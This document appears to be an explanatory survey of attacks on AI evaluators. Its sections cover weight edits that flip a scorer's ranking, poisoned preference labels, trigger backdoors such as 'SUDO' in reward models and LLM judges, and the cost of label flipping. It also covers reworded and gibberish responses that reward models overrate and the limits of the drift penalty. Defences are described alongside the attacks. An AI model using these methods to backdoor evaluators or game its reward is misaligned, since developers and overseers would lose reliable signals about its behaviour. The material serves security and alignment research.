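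For any d, an attacker who knows the true means can reverse the true ranking with a change of length just over 0.71. An attacker who has only the ten images could instead scale up the first row's δ to close the gap on new images, but its length would have to be about 10.

When w has length 1, the smallest change to w that closes the gap has length equal to the cosine of the angle between w and m_A − m_B. In high dimensions, noise makes m_A − m_B an almost random direction, which is nearly perpendicular to w, so a small rotation of w can reverse the order of the two averages. Using more images reduces the noise and brings the angle back to its true value, here 45 degrees.

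### Fitting the log and changing the ranking

Statisticians call a more extreme form of this effect data piling. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (Carmichael and Marron, 2017) describes an earlier result that when the dimension is at least n − 1, where n is the number of data points, some direction projects every point in one class onto a single value and every point in the other class onto a different one. With 50 logged images from each of two generators, A and B, and d ≥ 99, a linear scorer could therefore give all 50 images from A one score and all 50 from B another, even if A and B were the same generator.

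A direction works on new data only if the classes really differ. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) studies directions along which independent test data also pile up as the dimension grows and the sample size stays fixed, so that classification becomes nearly perfect. This can't happen in the example above if the noise is Gaussian, because the means stay √2 apart and even the best direction gives the correct generator for only 76% of new images, however large d is.

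Real generators may differ more than that, often in ways that have little to do with quality, as when one favours photographs and another cartoons. If the true means are 10 apart but the score gap is still 1, a weight change of length 0.1 reverses the ranking on new images as well as logged ones. The size of the change needed for a lasting attack therefore depends on the distance between the true means, and it falls with dimension only if the added coordinates increase that distance.

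People can also exploit noise in a fixed test set without changing the evaluator. *The Ladder* (2015) describes an attack on machine learning competitions in which a contestant submits random answers, keeps the submissions that happen to score above average, and combines them by majority vote. The combined answers rank higher on the public leaderboard even though the contestant has learned nothing that applies to new questions.

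Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, ran a similar attack on four language model benchmarks. They built random routers that send each prompt to one of two models, and combined the routers by majority vote using only limited leaderboard feedback. In one version, the leaderboard released a router's task scores only if no earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. Averaged over the benchmarks, the final router ranked first on the reused test data but not on held-out data in 95% of 250 trials. This fell to 49% when the leaderboard released only new records in the overall score.

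Changes chosen on logged data can also carry over to new data. In *Weight Coding* (2026), AI agents edited the weights of recommendation systems directly, searching for edits that did well on one day's data. On held-out days, the main gain, in how often relevant items appeared in the top ten, was 4.5 percentage points smaller on average but still positive. The paper cautions that this doesn't rule out overfitting or biases shared across the days.

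### Shuffling the log

Hosseini and colleagues propose shuffling part of the log before the bandit algorithm runs. They report that shuffling the first T/2 logged images significantly reduced the attack's success. On a linear scorer, shuffling T/4 reduced the success of all three versions of the attack, and shuffling 3T/4 reduced it further. They give no percentages in the text. They recorded a success rate of about 25% with unaltered weights, so that rate, rather than zero, is the baseline for judging the defence.

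The noise explanation accounts for this result. In the direct estimate for UCB, a δ of length 0.11 lowers the score of one particular image, the first from the best generator. If shuffling is equally likely to put any of 50 images first, the attacker has prepared for the right one only 2% of the time. The same δ lowers the expected score of the best generator's other images by only about 0.004.

Shuffling also breaks attacks that dictate every round, because one unexpected choice makes the later constraints wrong.

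But shuffling helps only if it changes which images enter an average. If explore-then-commit uses five images from each generator and the shuffle reorders those five, the averages stay the same and the attack still works. If the shuffle draws five at random from 100, the expected overlap with the original five is only 0.25 images per generator. At d = 1,000, the δ from the first row of the table then closes about 5% of the gap instead of all of it.

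An attacker who expects shuffling can prepare for every order. In the UCB example, this means lowering the scores of all 50 images that might come first. The images' vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the squared lengths of the individual changes to w add up. At d = 1,000, the total change has a length of about 0.11 × √50, or 0.8, which is seven times the length of the original change and 80% of the length of w. At d = 100,000, the total is only about 0.08. Shuffling therefore offers the least protection in high dimensions, where the original attack needs the smallest change. Hosseini and colleagues don't report a test against an attacker who plans for the shuffle.

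Images generated after the developer has fixed the scorer are a stronger obstacle, because the attacker can't fit noise that doesn't exist yet.

### What dimension means for a scorer that reads embeddings

Many image scorers first convert the picture into an embedding, a shorter list of numbers that represents its content, and apply their weights to that instead of to the pixels. LAION's first aesthetic predictor, trained on 5,000 rated images, takes CLIP embeddings as input. In the code that LAION (2022) published, which Hosseini and colleagues cite, the predictor is a single linear layer with 768 inputs for the larger CLIP model and 512 for the smaller one. If the attacker changes only this layer, d is 768 or 512 at any image resolution.

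That is still enough to exploit a small log. If the embeddings of the 500 logged images for one prompt are in general position, the attacker can choose the layer's 768 weights to give those images any scores, although the weights may have to change a lot. The attacker can't do this for all 15,000 images in the experiment at once.

Extra layers don't always expand the sets of scores that changing the weights can produce. IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* contains a later LAION predictor with five layers and about 928,000 weights. The code leaves out the nonlinear steps that usually separate layers, so the five layers together compute one weighted sum of the 768 inputs plus a constant. Changing the weights can only produce another such sum, though the extra layers can affect how long δ has to be.

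The same code scales every embedding to length 1, which removes a condition behind the 1/√d rate. In the synthetic data, each new coordinate adds one unit of noise, so the vectors get longer as d grows. Averages of vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so closing a gap of g by changing the weights of a single linear layer takes a δ at least g/2 long, however large d is. That change may still be small relative to w if w is long, so the angle between w and m_A − m_B is a better guide than d to the relative size of the change the attack needs. Anyone with the scorer and the log can calculate this angle.

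ImageReward also scores images from features instead of raw pixels, using a small network on top of BLIP (*ImageReward*, 2023). If the attacker changes weights inside such a network, the relevant dimension is the number of independent directions in which the score's gradient with respect to those weights varies across images. This can't exceed the number of weights the attacker changes.

Hosseini and colleagues didn't vary the dimension in their tests on ImageReward and the aesthetic model. The high success rates on real images show that the attack can work on such scorers, but the evidence that it gets easier as dimension increases comes from synthetic data.

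## How can poisoned training data corrupt an evaluator?

An attacker who controls a small share of an evaluator's training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the verdict when a trigger appears. The evaluator's accuracy on ordinary inputs can stay almost the same. Changing its verdicts in general, without a trigger, usually requires altering many more labels.

### How a label becomes a weight

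A linear reward model scores a response as w·φ, where φ is a list of numbers, or features, that represents the response, and w is the list of learned weights. For each training pair, v is the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the recorded choice a probability p, and each training step on the pair moves w by an amount proportional to (1 − p)v. If an attacker reverses the label, the movement is proportional to −pv instead. Reversing the label therefore changes every step on that pair by the same amount, proportional to −v, whatever the current value of w.

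*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves this for a simplified form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The paper gives a similar result for linear reward models.

Flipping labels gives an attacker less control than editing a finished model's weights, which allows any change. The attacker can only add up the v's of pairs already in the dataset, and the honest labels push the weights in the opposite direction. But flipping labels doesn't require access to the model file, and a checksum won't reveal it because the developer's own training run produces the corrupted weights.

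### Backdoors in reward models

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) planted backdoors in reward models built on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. Their attacker is an annotator who writes prompts asking for something harmful, adds "SUDO" at the end, and marks the more harmful of two responses as better.

Poisoning 0.5% of the training data (212 conversations) reduced the models' accuracy at picking the safer response from 75% to 44% when the prompt contained the trigger. Poisoning 4% reduced it to about 30%. Without the trigger, accuracy held up even when 10% of the data was poisoned. Six other triggers also worked, including a single dollar sign.

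Adding more poisoned data brought little further gain because the clean model was already wrong on about a quarter of the pairs, so reversing every verdict would lower its accuracy from 73% to 27%.

Both responses answer the same prompt, so adding points for the trigger would raise both scores equally and leave their order unchanged. The model has to learn to score harmfulness differently when the trigger is present.

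*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) measured how often the trigger reversed the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter model, released by Rando and Tramèr, whose training data was 10% poisoned. Among response pairs that the model first judged correctly, the trigger reversed 92.5% of verdicts on harmlessness data and 96.9% on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers. Rewording the responses, or adding stock phrases of praise and warning, reversed only 24–31% of the model's correct verdicts.

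A backdoor in the reward model doesn't always carry over to the language model trained on its scores. Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5% of the data to transfer it, although less was enough with longer training or a single harmful topic. During reinforcement learning, the attacker can't write the language model's responses, so the language model has to produce harmful ones itself before the reward model can give them high scores.

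Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs without a reward model, but poisoned pairs can still have only a weak effect on the model's behavior. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoning 10% of the preference pairs made a Pythia model give the attacker's desired response 30% of the time and a Qwen model 7% of the time.

### Detecting and suppressing the trigger

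*Preference Instability in Reward Models* looks for the backdoor inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal signals as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. The researchers trained a small classifier on the differences between the two responses' features to tell triggered pairs from ordinary ones. On the harmlessness data, it was 92.7% accurate, compared with 54.3% for the same classifier on the raw signals. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 99.3% and 88.7%.

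They then tried three repairs that don't change the reward model's weights. Raw steering subtracts the average shift that the trigger causes in the raw signals. Feature steering suppresses the 200 autoencoder features that rise most when the trigger appears. Residual correction learns an adjustment to the score from all the features.

| Repair | Reversed verdicts restored (harmlessness / TruthfulQA) | Correct verdicts kept on ordinary inputs (harmlessness / TruthfulQA) |
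|---|---|---|
| Raw steering | 0.8% / 2.0% | 98.1% / 90.0% |
| Feature steering | 95.1% / 95.5% | 95.6% / 94.0% |
| Residual correction | 21.3% / 91.5% | 97.7% / 99.5% |

Feature steering works well here, but it needs examples that contain the trigger, and a developer who has those could simply search prompts for the word "SUDO". The researchers tested the detector on unfamiliar attacks against a different reward model, but not on an unfamiliar trigger. Its accuracy fell from 93.9% to 83.1% on new stock phrases, and from 94.6% to 72.5% when a different language model did the rewording.

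### Backdoors in LLM judges

In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked a judge that they had fine-tuned from Mistral-7B to grade answers from 1 to 5. The attacker also controlled a model under evaluation, which put a trigger in every answer. The trigger was a rare word ("cf"), a writing style or a sentence structure.

The study considers three levels of access. An attacker with minimal access posts text online and hopes that developers collect it, so the attacker can put the trigger into good answers but can't change their grades. A malicious annotator has partial access and can also set the grades. An attacker with full access, such as someone who trains a judge and publishes it, can also choose which examples to poison. The table shows the share of answers to 80 prompts that received the top grade, before and after poisoning 10% of the judge's training data.

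| Access | Rare word | Style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0% → 1.25% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Partial | 0% → 25% | 13.8% → 85% | 0% → 10% |
| Full | 0% → 93.8% | 5% → 62.5% | 5% → 87.5% |

With minimal access, the attack had almost no effect by this measure, although the average grade with the rare word rose from 1.31 to 2.33. Tong and colleagues conclude that the attack gets stronger with more access, but the style trigger worked better with partial access than with full access.

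The paper's best-known attack poisoned 1% of the data and raised the share of top grades to 81.2%. That attack used a rare word and full access, so it is little evidence of what a dishonest annotator could do with 1% of the labels.

The full-access rare-word attack can sometimes be noticed from a drop in the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers. For a judge that compares two answers, agreement fell from 78.75% to 53.8% after the attack. For the grading judge, it changed little, from 42.5% to 45%.

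The most effective defence was averaging the weights of two judges fine-tuned from the same base model, one for grading and one for comparing. Averaging halves the changes that fine-tuning made to each judge's weights, including those that created its backdoor. In the full-access rare-word test, top grades fell from 93.8% to 0% and agreement with GPT-4o-mini rose to 53.8%, even though both judges were poisoned. Further training on clean data reduced top grades to 6.25%, while adding worked examples to the prompt reduced them only to 75%. These tests used the rare word, so they don't show whether averaging also works against the subtler triggers.

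### Why different flips can teach the same reward

Without a trigger, the attacker has to outweigh honest labels on the same kind of input, so the number of flipped labels matters more. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* shows that many different sets of flips produce exactly the same reward function, so the attacker can look for the set with the fewest.

Suppose a reward model has one feature, length in hundreds of words, and four training pairs. An attacker wants it to prefer longer responses.

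| Pair | Length difference | Original choice | After flipping pairs 1 and 2 | After flipping pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Shorter | Longer | Shorter |
| 2 | 1 | Shorter | Longer | Shorter |
| 3 | 2 | Shorter | Shorter | Longer |
| 4 | 2 | Longer | Longer | Longer |
| Total difference where the longer response won | | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Learned weight on length | | −0.42 | +0.42 | +0.42 |

Training stops when the model's predicted total, 2/(1 + exp(−w)) + 4/(1 + exp(−2w)), equals the recorded total. The labels affect the learned weight only through the recorded total, so flipping pair 3 has the same effect on the weight as flipping pairs 1 and 2 together.

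With n features there are n such totals. Let Φ be the matrix with one column per pair, holding the first response's features minus the second's. Let θ_O list the share of annotators who originally preferred the first response in each pair, and θ_A the shares after some existing attack. The cheapest equivalent attack changes the shares by the ζ that solves this problem:

minimise ‖ζ‖ subject to Φζ = Φ(θ_A − θ_O) and −θ_O ≤ ζ ≤ 1 − θ_O

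The equation keeps all n totals the same as in the existing attack, and the inequalities keep every share between 0 and 1. If the norm sums absolute changes, it equals the number of flips, and standard linear programming software finds the minimum. The solution may include fractional flips, which the attacker then has to round.

### Lower and upper bounds

Let a = θ_A − θ_O be the existing attack, and let Pa be its projection onto the row space of Φ, the part of the label changes that affects the totals. The minimum number of flips is at least

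‖Pa‖₂² / ‖Pa‖∞

In the example, flipping pairs 1 and 2 gives a = (1, 1, 0, 0) and Pa = (0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4). The bound is 0.4/0.4 = 1, so one flip is the fewest possible.

The upper bound comes from mixing a with Pa. Both produce the right totals, but Pa alone may push some shares below 0 or above 1, and mixing in enough of a brings them back into range. This rarely helps when each pair has a single label, because the attacked shares are then already at 0 or 1. Unless Pa happens to stay within those limits by itself, the bound is just the original cost. Here the bound is 2.

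In the paper's tests on synthetic data, the sum of the absolute entries of Pa (1.2 in the example) was a better guide, although no theorem guarantees it. When this sum was below the size of the original attack, the smallest possible attack always fell between the lower bound and the sum, which was three or four times the lower bound.

### When the savings are large

In a dataset with N pairs, the attacker chooses N labels to match n totals. If n is much smaller than N, many combinations of labels match the totals. If n is at least N and the columns of Φ are linearly independent, only the original attack's labels match them.

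For K random flips and random features, the projection keeps about n/N of the squared length of a. Spreading this over N entries gives a sum of about 0.8√(nK). When the original attack flips 10% of the labels, the sum drops below K once N exceeds about 6.4n. In the synthetic tests, savings began at about N = 5n.

The researchers also tried to improve the efficiency of *RLHFPoison* (2023), an attack that makes models write longer answers. The attack selects pairs in which flipping the preference label would favour the longer response, and excludes those where the reward model strongly prefers one response. It flipped 5% of the labels in each dataset. The researchers then used DPO to train three language models, whose feature vectors had 3,072 to 5,120 dimensions.

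- On PKU-SafeRLHF, with 73,907 pairs, the cheaper attack needed 8–13% fewer flips.
- On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices, with 160,800 pairs, it needed 20–30% fewer.
- On a dataset with 3,820 pairs, a fifth of which the researchers held back for testing, it saved nothing.

For Llama-2-7B, the rough formula predicts savings of 16% and 43% on the two larger datasets. The measured savings were 11% and 30%, so the formula ranks the two datasets correctly even though these flips weren't random.

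Some of the reduction in flips came from accepting a weaker attack. For Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, the number of flips fell by 30%, but the increase in answer length fell from 55% to 27%. A fair test would compare the reduced attack with the original after dropping 30% of the original's flips. The reduced attack still uses about 5,600 flips, far more than a single careless or dishonest annotator is likely to supply.

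The theory assumes fixed features, but DPO changed them during these tests. The paper proves that if the model can learn whatever features suit the attacker, the n conditions may shrink to one, which could make the attack much easier. It describes this worst case as too pessimistic, because training would have to produce exactly those features.

### Why more dimensions make one attack harder and the other easier

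Adding features never reduces the minimum number of labels an attacker must flip, provided the target is the same reward function. In the synthetic tests described earlier, however, editing the weights directly gets easier as features are added. Both results can hold because each extra feature gives an attacker who edits weights one more number to choose, while an attacker who flips labels has one more total to match.

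Suppose the example has a second feature that differs only in pairs 1 and 2, by 1 each. Flipping those pairs raises the second feature's total by 2, while flipping pair 3 leaves it unchanged. The two attacks now teach different rewards, so an attacker who wants the reward from the first attack again needs two flips.

The attackers' goals also differ. The weight attack only has to change the order of certain logged images, which it can do by exploiting noise in the images. The label attack has to reproduce a whole reward function. If it only had to make one response outscore another, it would have to satisfy one inequality instead of n equations, and the theorem about extra features wouldn't apply.

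### Steering DPO towards a chosen policy

Yang and colleagues study an attacker who flips preference labels to make DPO produce a particular policy, meaning a particular way of assigning probabilities to responses. Let g be the gradient of the clean training loss at that policy. Each flip adds a fixed vector to the gradient, and training settles at the policy only if the total gradient there is zero, so these vectors must sum to −g. Each vector has length at most 2β, where β is a DPO setting, so the attack needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips.

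Flipping a preference label shifts the training gradient, and shifts in different directions add up to less than shifts in the same direction. If each shift has length 1 and the cosine between any two is at most μ, then K flips can't cancel a gradient longer than √(K + μK(K − 1)). For ten flips, this limit is about 3.2 if the shifts are perpendicular and 10 if they point the same way. A dataset with varied preference pairs can therefore rule out some attacks.

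Finding the smallest set of flips is NP-hard in general. The researchers offer a slow lattice method for small datasets and a fast greedy method that repeatedly picks the pair whose effect when flipped best aligns with what remains of −g. They tested the lattice method on 50 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset with 7 flips, and the greedy method on 401 pairs with 10 flips.

The researchers flipped 7 or 10 random pairs themselves, took the result as the target, and checked whether the algorithms could find the flips again, so these numbers don't measure how many flips a harmful policy requires. In a direct comparison on 50 pairs, both methods found all seven flips. Retraining on those labels moved the policy 0.224 away from the clean one and to within about 0.012 of the target, measured by the sum of absolute differences in probability.

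A defender can also use the fixed push. Its size doesn't depend on the label, so the defender can calculate it without knowing which labels are false. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) remove the K pairs with the largest pushes before training, or give them less weight. They prove a limit on how far any K flips can then move the gradient from its clean value.

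That limit includes the harm from discarding honest data. In the four-pair example, removing pair 3 blocks the one-flip attack, but it also moves the learned weight from −0.42 to 0 when there is no attack. Removing one pair from a large dataset would matter far less.

### Chosen flips and random noise at the same rate

Reward models tolerate a lot of random label noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 84.3% to 80.4% with 25% noise and to 75.7% with 50%. At 100% noise it was 53.2%, close to guessing, which suggests that the noise replaced labels at random instead of reversing them. If so, about half of the replaced labels would still be correct, and 50% noise would reverse only about 25% of all labels.

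In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed labels in HH-RLHF and measured the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses. For a model with 86 million parameters, the gap halved when 16% of the labels were wrong. For a model with 2 billion, it halved at 33%. Accuracy was a poor warning sign, falling by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were wrong.

Wu also tested whether the choice of pairs matters, using the smaller model and the same 30% rate. Reversing the pairs with the smallest score gaps changed 40% of the model's verdicts, while reversing those with the largest gaps changed 23%. Random reversals changed 11% of verdicts at a 10% rate and 44% at a 50% rate. A poor choice of pairs can therefore make an attack much less effective. Wu selected pairs by score gap alone, so an attacker who optimised the choice might do more damage.

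In the linear model, flipping pairs with large score gaps should do the most damage, because those pairs then push hardest against the original preference. But the reward models in Wu's experiment behave differently, possibly because they learn their own features during training.

Rando and Tramèr found that the choice of which pairs to poison made little difference for backdoors. They compared poisoning conversations at random with poisoning only those where a clean reward model gave the largest score gap between the harmless and harmful responses. At equal poisoning rates, the two methods reduced accuracy by almost the same amount.

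## How are reward models led to overrate bad responses?

Rewording or reformatting responses can reverse many of a reward model's rankings, even without a search for changes that work. To make the reward model score clearly bad responses above good ones almost every time, an attacker usually has to use optimisation, training another model on the scores. Most of the attacks described here need only those scores, not the reward model's weights or training data.

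### Edits made without looking at the score

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 transformations to the response pairs in RewardBench and measured how often ten leading reward models still scored the better response higher. They designed each transformation to preserve the meaning, or at least the correct ranking, and none depends on the models' scores. Most transformations change both responses in a pair, so an edit that lowers both scores by the same amount does not change which one scores higher.

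The table shows the accuracy of three of the models before and after eight of the changes. Guessing would give 50%.

| Change | Skywork-Reward 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% | 95% → 95% |
| Keyboard typos in 30% of words | 91% → 87% | 88% → 82% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
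| Look-alike characters from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
| Maths: answer formats swapped | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
| Code: "bad" after every line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 96% → 94% | 99% → 99% |
| Code: "bad" after each line of the better program, "good" after each line of the worse one | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |
| Code: the other program added where it never runs | 93% → 15% | 96% → 39% | 99% → 49% |

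Look-alike characters bring accuracy close to 50%, which suggests that the models get little information from the altered text, even though it looks the same to a person. The false comments push eight of the ten models below 50%. Those models give the comments more weight than the code. Putting the same comment on both programs has little effect on most models, so the drop in accuracy comes from the contrast between "good" and "bad". An attacker who controls only one program could add only one of the two comments.

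The maths result exposes a flaw in the original RewardBench, where the correct solution to a maths problem always puts its answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. Some models had evidently learned to reward the box, so part of their original accuracy came from the format. The scoring-layer model with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

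A fall in accuracy also understates how many verdicts changed, because some wrong verdicts become right. A fall from 91% to 75% means that at least 16% of verdicts went from right to wrong. The accuracy of one of the weaker models, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, rose from 75% to 80% when the researchers deleted random characters.

Earlier reward models often failed at a more basic task, telling which answer matched a question. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) paired similar questions that have different answers, such as one about additive primary colours and one about subtractive ones. Reward models built on LLaMA-7B gave the matching answer the higher score only 53.6% of the time, while people chose it about 83% of the time. On ordinary test pairs, the same models were right 75.6% of the time.

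### Training a model to find the errors

Bukharin and colleagues replaced fixed edits with a search. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that the target reward model scores above average and a second reward model scores as low as possible. For a prompt x and a response y, let R₁ be the target's score, R₂ the second model's score, and T(x) the target's average score for an ordinary model's responses to x. The attacking model earns

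R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

R₁(x, y) − C otherwise

The researchers rescaled both reward models' scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and tried λ = 8, 10 and 12. The constant C is a penalty of 25 points for missing the threshold.

Suppose T(x) = 0 and λ = 10. A good response that both reward models score at 2 gets a reward of 2 − 20 = −18. A bad response that the target scores at 0.5 and the second model scores at −2 gets 0.5 + 20 = 20.5. A response that the target scores at −0.5 gets −25.5, whatever the second model's score. The attacking model therefore gains little by raising the target's score far above average. It gets nearly all its reward by lowering the second model's score without letting the target's score fall below the threshold.

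Each part of the formula matters. On the training prompts, the full method met the strict criterion 92.9% of the time. This fell to 16.4% with λ = 1 and to zero without the threshold, presumably because the attacking model could then write text that both reward models scored low. The full method also keeps only attempts with an unusually large gap between the two scores. Without this filter, the success rate was 73.3%. The filter doesn't use the gold score, so a real attacker could apply it.

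In the controlled experiments, the target and the second reward model learned from the same gold model labels and differed only in the order of their training data. That difference was enough for the attack to work, which suggests that many of a reward model's errors arise by chance in a single training run. The attack can't find errors that both models share.

The table compares the methods on 128 held-out prompts by the standard criterion (the gold score reverses the target's ranking) and the strict one (the gold score is far below average).

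| Attack | Standard criterion | Strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |
| TextFooler (synonym swaps) | 18.8% | 0% |
| Excessive training on the target's score | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Rewriting in another style | 0% | 0% |

The gap between 100% and 18.8% exaggerates how much better Adv-RM's search is than TextFooler's. TextFooler swaps words for synonyms, which should leave a response about as good as before, so it has almost no way to meet the strict criterion. Some of its successes on the standard criterion may be near-ties. The Adv-RM attacker can write anything, including text far worse than any synonym swap would produce.

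### Attacks on three leading reward models

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three of the highest-scoring models on RewardBench. Real reward models have no built-in gold score, so four human annotators and two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3 405B, judged the responses. The annotators compared 50 samples per method, and the language models compared responses to 128 prompts. The table shows how often each judge found that the attacked model had picked the worse response.

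| Target | Attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | Adv-RM | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | TextFooler | 20% | 56% | 2% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Adv-RM | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | TextFooler | 13% | 27% | 1% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Adv-RM | 79% | 76% | 82% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | TextFooler | 18% | 38% | 2% |

Adv-RM beat TextFooler on every target and with every judge, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. TextFooler's success rate against the Skywork model was 2% according to Llama and 56% according to DeepSeek-R1. For Adv-RM, judges disagreed most on Llama-Nemotron 70B, where people counted 83% of attacks as successful and Llama 3 405B counted only 24%. The researchers point out that an attack may fool the judge as well as the target and so be counted as a failure. Llama-Nemotron 70B and Llama 3 405B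 also both come from the Llama family, so they could share some weaknesses.

The attack exposed a different fault in each reward model. Skywork-Gemma gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron rewarded long texts with nonsense in the middle, and Nemotron-4 340B rewarded text without punctuation. Attacks transferred weakly to the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models. An attacker who doesn't know which reward model a developer uses would therefore have trouble reusing these attacks.

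Training the attacking model took about 12 hours on 16 A100 GPUs, roughly as long as ordinary training against a reward model. The attack is therefore practical for a developer who wants to test a reward model. The researchers later used the responses it found as training data.

### Optimised gibberish

Adv-RM's attacker starts from a normal chatbot and mostly writes readable text. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, removed that limit. Their attack also trains a language model by reinforcement learning, but it changes the text before the reward model sees it:

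1. The attacking model writes a response, which is a sequence of token numbers.
2. A fixed mapping turns each number into a different token, so fluent text becomes gibberish.
3. The reward model scores the gibberish as an answer to the original prompt.
4. Training makes the attacking model more likely to write whatever led to a high score.

The mapping never changes, so the attacking model can learn which of its own tokens lead to high-scoring gibberish. One of the two mappings tested passes the token numbers from one model family to a reward model from another, whose vocabulary assigns those numbers to different pieces of text. The other shuffles a single vocabulary at random. The attack needs only the target reward model's scores. It doesn't need a second reward model to identify bad responses, because anyone reading the output can see that it is bad.

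The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. The researchers trained on 10,000 real user prompts and tested on 100 others, with eight responses to each. An attack succeeded if it scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Response | Average score | Beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – |
| 2,048 random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
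| Shuffled vocabulary, before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
| Different vocabulary, after training | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| Shuffled vocabulary, after training | +43.78 | 100% |

The random tokens show that this reward model doesn't give high scores to unfamiliar text in general. But the attacker had far more tries. It would use 80,000 scored responses in one pass over the training prompts, while the random control had eight per prompt.

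More random tries would probably not have closed the gap with GPT-5. The best of eight random sequences scored about 1.1 points above the random average, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 if the scores follow a bell curve. GPT-5's average would then be about 27 standard deviations above the random average, and the best of a million random sequences would score only about half a point above zero. Random search would have a better chance if extreme scores were more common than a bell curve predicts.

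The untrained shuffle resembles the attack more closely than random tokens do, because it uses the same mapping and starts from the same model. Its average was almost 15 points lower than the random tokens' average, yet nine of its 800 responses scored higher than GPT-5's. Different kinds of gibberish get very different scores, and uniformly random tokens are only one kind. With the mapping held fixed, training raised the average by about 62 points.

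Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on a Qwen-based reward model. GPT-5's answers scored +8.12 on average, while the two attacks averaged +16.86 and +14.81 and outscored GPT-5's answer 97.9% and 92.9% of the time. Random tokens outscored it 1% of the time.

### The effect of response length

Length alone can't explain these scores, even though many reward models favour longer answers, because the random sequences were also 2,048 tokens long. The researchers also shortened the successful responses from attacks on the Llama-based model that used different vocabularies. Every version cut to 1,792 tokens or fewer scored below GPT-5's average. Restoring the last 256 tokens raised the average score from about +7 to more than +30.

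The pattern may work only when it is long enough, or the last 256 tokens may matter because of what they contain or because they come last. Cutting 256 tokens from the beginning instead would help separate these explanations, but the researchers report cuts only from the end.

A developer could block these responses with a limit of 1,792 tokens. But the attacker trained with a limit of 2,048 and could retrain with a shorter one. The experiment doesn't show how well an attack would work under the shorter limit.

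### What the usual penalty for drifting prevents

Ordinary training against a reward model usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the original language model. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original's. It is the average of ln(P/Q) over the trained model's responses, where P is the probability that the trained model gives a response and Q is the probability that the original gave it. The setting β controls how much each unit of drift, called a nat, costs. Zhang and colleagues set β to zero.

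Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, calculated what gibberish would cost with the penalty in place. They used a gradient search to find 133-token sequences that a reward model called Starling 7B scored highly. The best had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2, or about 10 nats per token. A model that gave this response 1% of the time would drift by

0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats

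and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. For the same 13.35 nats, the model could choose all its responses from the top one in 600,000 of its ordinary ones.

At 10 nats per token, 2,048 tokens of gibberish would total about 20,000 nats. The shuffled-vocabulary attack beat GPT-5's answers by 26 points on average, so any β above about 0.0013 would cancel the advantage. Shen and colleagues started with β = 0.2 in their training, although their reward model used a different scale. The true total is probably lower because the gibberish contains many repeated strings, which a language model predicts more easily after the first few repetitions.

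The penalty is much less effective against tricks that leave the response readable. Suppose the original model would have used a stock phrase once in 1,000 responses. Even if the trained model uses it every time, the phrase adds at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to the measured divergence from the original model. With β = 0.2, that subtracts at most 1.4 points, and the phrase may easily raise the reward model's score by more than that.

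The penalty also does not guarantee safety against rare, extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that it can fail completely if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger. Suppose an error adds 1,000 points to a response's score, and the trained model triggers it once in 1,000 responses, raising the average score by 1 point. The drift is only about 0.01 nats if the original model triggered the error once in a billion responses, but about 1 nat if the original probability was e^−1000. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can gain any amount of reward with almost no drift by exploiting larger and rarer errors, while its responses get no better on average.

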